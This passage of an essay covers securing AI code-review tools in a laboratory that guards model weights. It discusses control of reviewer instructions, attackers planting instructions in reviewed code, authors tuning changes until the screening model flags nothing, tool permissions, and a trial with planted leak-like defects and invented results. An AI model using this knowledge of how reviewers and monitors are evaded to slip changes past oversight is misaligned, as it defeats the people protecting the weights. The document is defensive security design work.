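If a tool influences approval, whoever controls its instructions can too. If a researcher added a line telling the tool to report nothing in the job settings folder, the tool would fail to report the edited checkpoint path and every similar edit afterwards, which could be worse than approving one bad change.

The same goes for the approval policy, the prompts and the choice of model version, so changing any of these should take two people. For a laboratory protecting weights, I would require two people other than the author, at least one of them from the security team. The files that instruct the reviewer are easy to overlook. According to GitHub, Copilot's reviewer also reads AGENTS.md, a file of instructions for coding agents, and reusable instructions called skills.

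*PR Routing & Approval*, from the AI code editor company Cursor, describes one useful safeguard. When a change edits the approval policy, Cursor's approval agent reviews it under the version already in the shared code, so the change can't relax its own review. If the agent can't determine that version, it requires a human reviewer. Copilot reads instructions from the author's edited copy, which is much less suitable here.

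Cursor's safeguard covers only the change that edits the policy. Once someone merges a weaker policy, it applies to later changes. Cursor's agent also follows the more specific policy when two conflict, so a lenient policy for one folder could override a strict company-wide one. New policy files therefore need the same protection as edits to existing ones.

GitHub's rule requiring approval from a named team can enforce much of this, and a company can apply it to all its repositories (GitHub, 2025). The laboratory could put its policies, prompts and model settings in one folder and require two approvals from an all-human team.

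Some controls are settings rather than files. According to GitHub, Copilot's folder exclusions are a repository setting, so one administrator could hide a folder from the tool without submitting a change. The laboratory should require a second administrator to approve changes to such settings, or at least alert the security team whenever they change.

Two-person control can conflict with how teams improve their tools. Anthropic advises teams to add a correction to their shared instruction file the second time a review flags the same mistake, which could mean frequent edits. Keeping everyday coding advice in one file and a short list of security rules in another would help, with two-person control only on the second. Short lists probably also work better. Anthropic warns that long review instructions dilute the rules that matter most, and until June 2026 Copilot read only the first 4,000 characters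 of an instruction file.

Test results apply only to the model version tested. An update might catch more bugs overall but miss a kind of leak that the old version caught. Customers of a hosted tool may not control when it changes. Anthropic, for example, uses developers' ratings of findings to tune its reviewer. A laboratory should keep using the version it tested where it can, and otherwise repeat its tests regularly.

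### Should a different model family do the review?

For ordinary bugs in code, the tests by Song and by Xiang and colleagues gave mixed evidence for using a different model family.

The security argument for using a different model after submission is stronger, though nobody seems to have tested it. An author who rewrites her change until the screening tool flags nothing knows roughly what the same model, with the same instructions, will find after she submits it. A different model, with instructions she can't read, makes that preparation less useful. It also gives some protection if an attacker has compromised the model that wrote the code.

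A second supplier adds another company that may receive the code, another account to secure and another set of false alarms. I would consider one only for the small group of sensitive changes, and I would show its findings after the human reviewer has given a verdict. If the laboratory can't accept another supplier, it can at least run the AI reviewer in a fresh session with different instructions.

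### Where the tool runs and what it can touch

An AI tool has to receive code to review it, which can be a serious obstacle in a secure research environment. Some teams at WirelessCar were not allowed to share any source code with AI tools.

| Where the AI reviewer runs | Who receives the code | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's managed service | The vendor | The laboratory depends on the vendor's security and retention rules |
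| The laboratory's own build system, with a model in the cloud | The cloud provider or model vendor | The laboratory controls the process, but the code still leaves |
| Entirely inside the secure environment | Nobody outside | The laboratory must host a capable model and keep it up to date |

The first option can conflict with a laboratory's existing protections. Help Net Security reports that the security tool Claude Ship is unavailable to organisations with zero data retention or customer-managed encryption keys. Zero data retention means that the vendor keeps no copy of the code for an intruder to steal later. Customer-managed keys let the customer cut off access to encrypted data. A laboratory that gave up either protection to get faster reviews would weaken its security.

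Such a laboratory can instead run Claude in its own build system and send the model calls through its account at Amazon, Google or Microsoft. That may suit code that is confidential but not critical. For code that describes how to reach the weights, an internal model is safer. A company that develops frontier models already has a capable one, although that model may have written the code.

The AI reviewer needs to read enough to understand a change, including the surrounding code and a list of protected folders, but it doesn't need the model weights, passwords or an internet connection. A laboratory shouldn't hide sensitive code from an internal reviewer just because it hid that code from an outside service.

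Write access should be narrower still. A reviewer only has to post comments, but installing a tool can grant more access than that. Anthropic says its Code Review tool reads repository contents and writes to pull requests and check results. Installing it also grants a broader set of permissions shared with other Claude features. An administrator who approves the full set for a tool that only comments gives it permissions it doesn't need.

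An attacker can plant instructions in the code that an AI reviewer reads, and a tool that can push edits or start jobs might act on them. A tool that can only comment could still post a misleading review, but it couldn't change the code or access the weights. For sensitive repositories, I would have the author run tools that push fixes, such as PR Steward, only before submitting the code for review.

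### A trial with planted defects

A laboratory can test these choices on its own reviewers before it lets a tool influence approval. It would first run the tool without authority, for example in the observe-only mode that Anthropic recommends for Claude Approvals. The laboratory can measure how much time the tool saves during ordinary work, but it has to plant attacks to test how the tool handles them.

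The defects should look like leaks but do no harm. One might send a checkpoint of random numbers to an open folder, another log values from a dummy model, and a third connect to an address that the security team owns. Cooperating researchers would submit them under their own names, mixed with normal work. Two organisers would hold the list of defects, and the scheduler would block any listed change from running, even if a reviewer approved it.

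Reviewers should know that a trial is under way, but not which changes are part of it. The laboratory would assign each planted change at random to one of three methods: no AI review, AI review first, or human verdict first. For each change it would record

- the time spent waiting, reading and reworking, up to human approval
- whether the tool flagged the planted line, and how many false alarms it raised
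- whether the reviewer found the defect, both before and after seeing the AI review where the order allows it.

Laboratories should measure the time to human approval. Anthropic suggests that teams track the time to first review, but this falls to minutes when a bot comments first, even if the researcher waits just as long for approval. A review should count as a miss if it times out or if the tool skips it because the company has reached its monthly spending cap, which can happen with Anthropic's service.

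The human-verdict-first group gives the clearest view of how far the two checks overlap. Suppose 60 planted defects produce these invented results:

| | Reviewer found it alone | Reviewer missed it alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flagged it | 30 | 12 | 42 |
| Tool missed it | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| Total | 42 | 18 | 60 |

The tool and the reviewer each missed 30 per cent of the 60 defects, and both missed the same 10 per cent. If their misses were independent, the overlap would have been 9 per cent, so the tool adds a lot here. But with so few defects, the true overlap could be anywhere from about 4 to 20 per cent.

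A perfect result would also leave some doubt. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of missing none of 60 defects is (1 − p)⁶⁰. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the 95 per cent upper bound, which the earlier 3 / n rule approximates:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

The laboratory could then say that the miss rate is probably below about 5 per cent for the kinds of defect it planted. If the 60 defects were ten examples each of six kinds, the upper bound for any one kind would be about 26 per cent. An attacker who knows which kind is missed most often will use it, so testing a few dangerous kinds thoroughly would be better than trying one example of everything. Planting more defects can't establish the miss rate for an attack that the organisers didn't think of.

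Comparing two orders of reading takes more data. With 60 defects in each group, the trial would have about a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of 24 against 48 per cent. For the same chance of detecting 24 against 30 per cent, it would need more than 800 in each group. These calculations treat every review as independent, but a secure environment may have only five eligible reviewers, and the results would mostly describe those five people.

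The trial would probably overstate reviewers' skill, because they know that defects have been planted and come across them far more often than they would real attacks. Organisers should not punish reviewers for individual results, or they may start flagging everything. Planting a few defects each month after the trial could help keep reviewers attentive, since a reviewer who never finds an attack has little reason to expect one.

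Human reviewers would need 45 hours to read 180 planted changes at 15 minutes each, and writing the changes would take more time. Retesting the tool alone is much cheaper. At Anthropic's average price of $15 to $25 a review, rerunning it on 60 saved defects would cost $900 to $1,500, so a laboratory could do this whenever the model or its instructions change. People who write ordinary changes should not have access to the saved set, because they could use it to learn what the tool misses.
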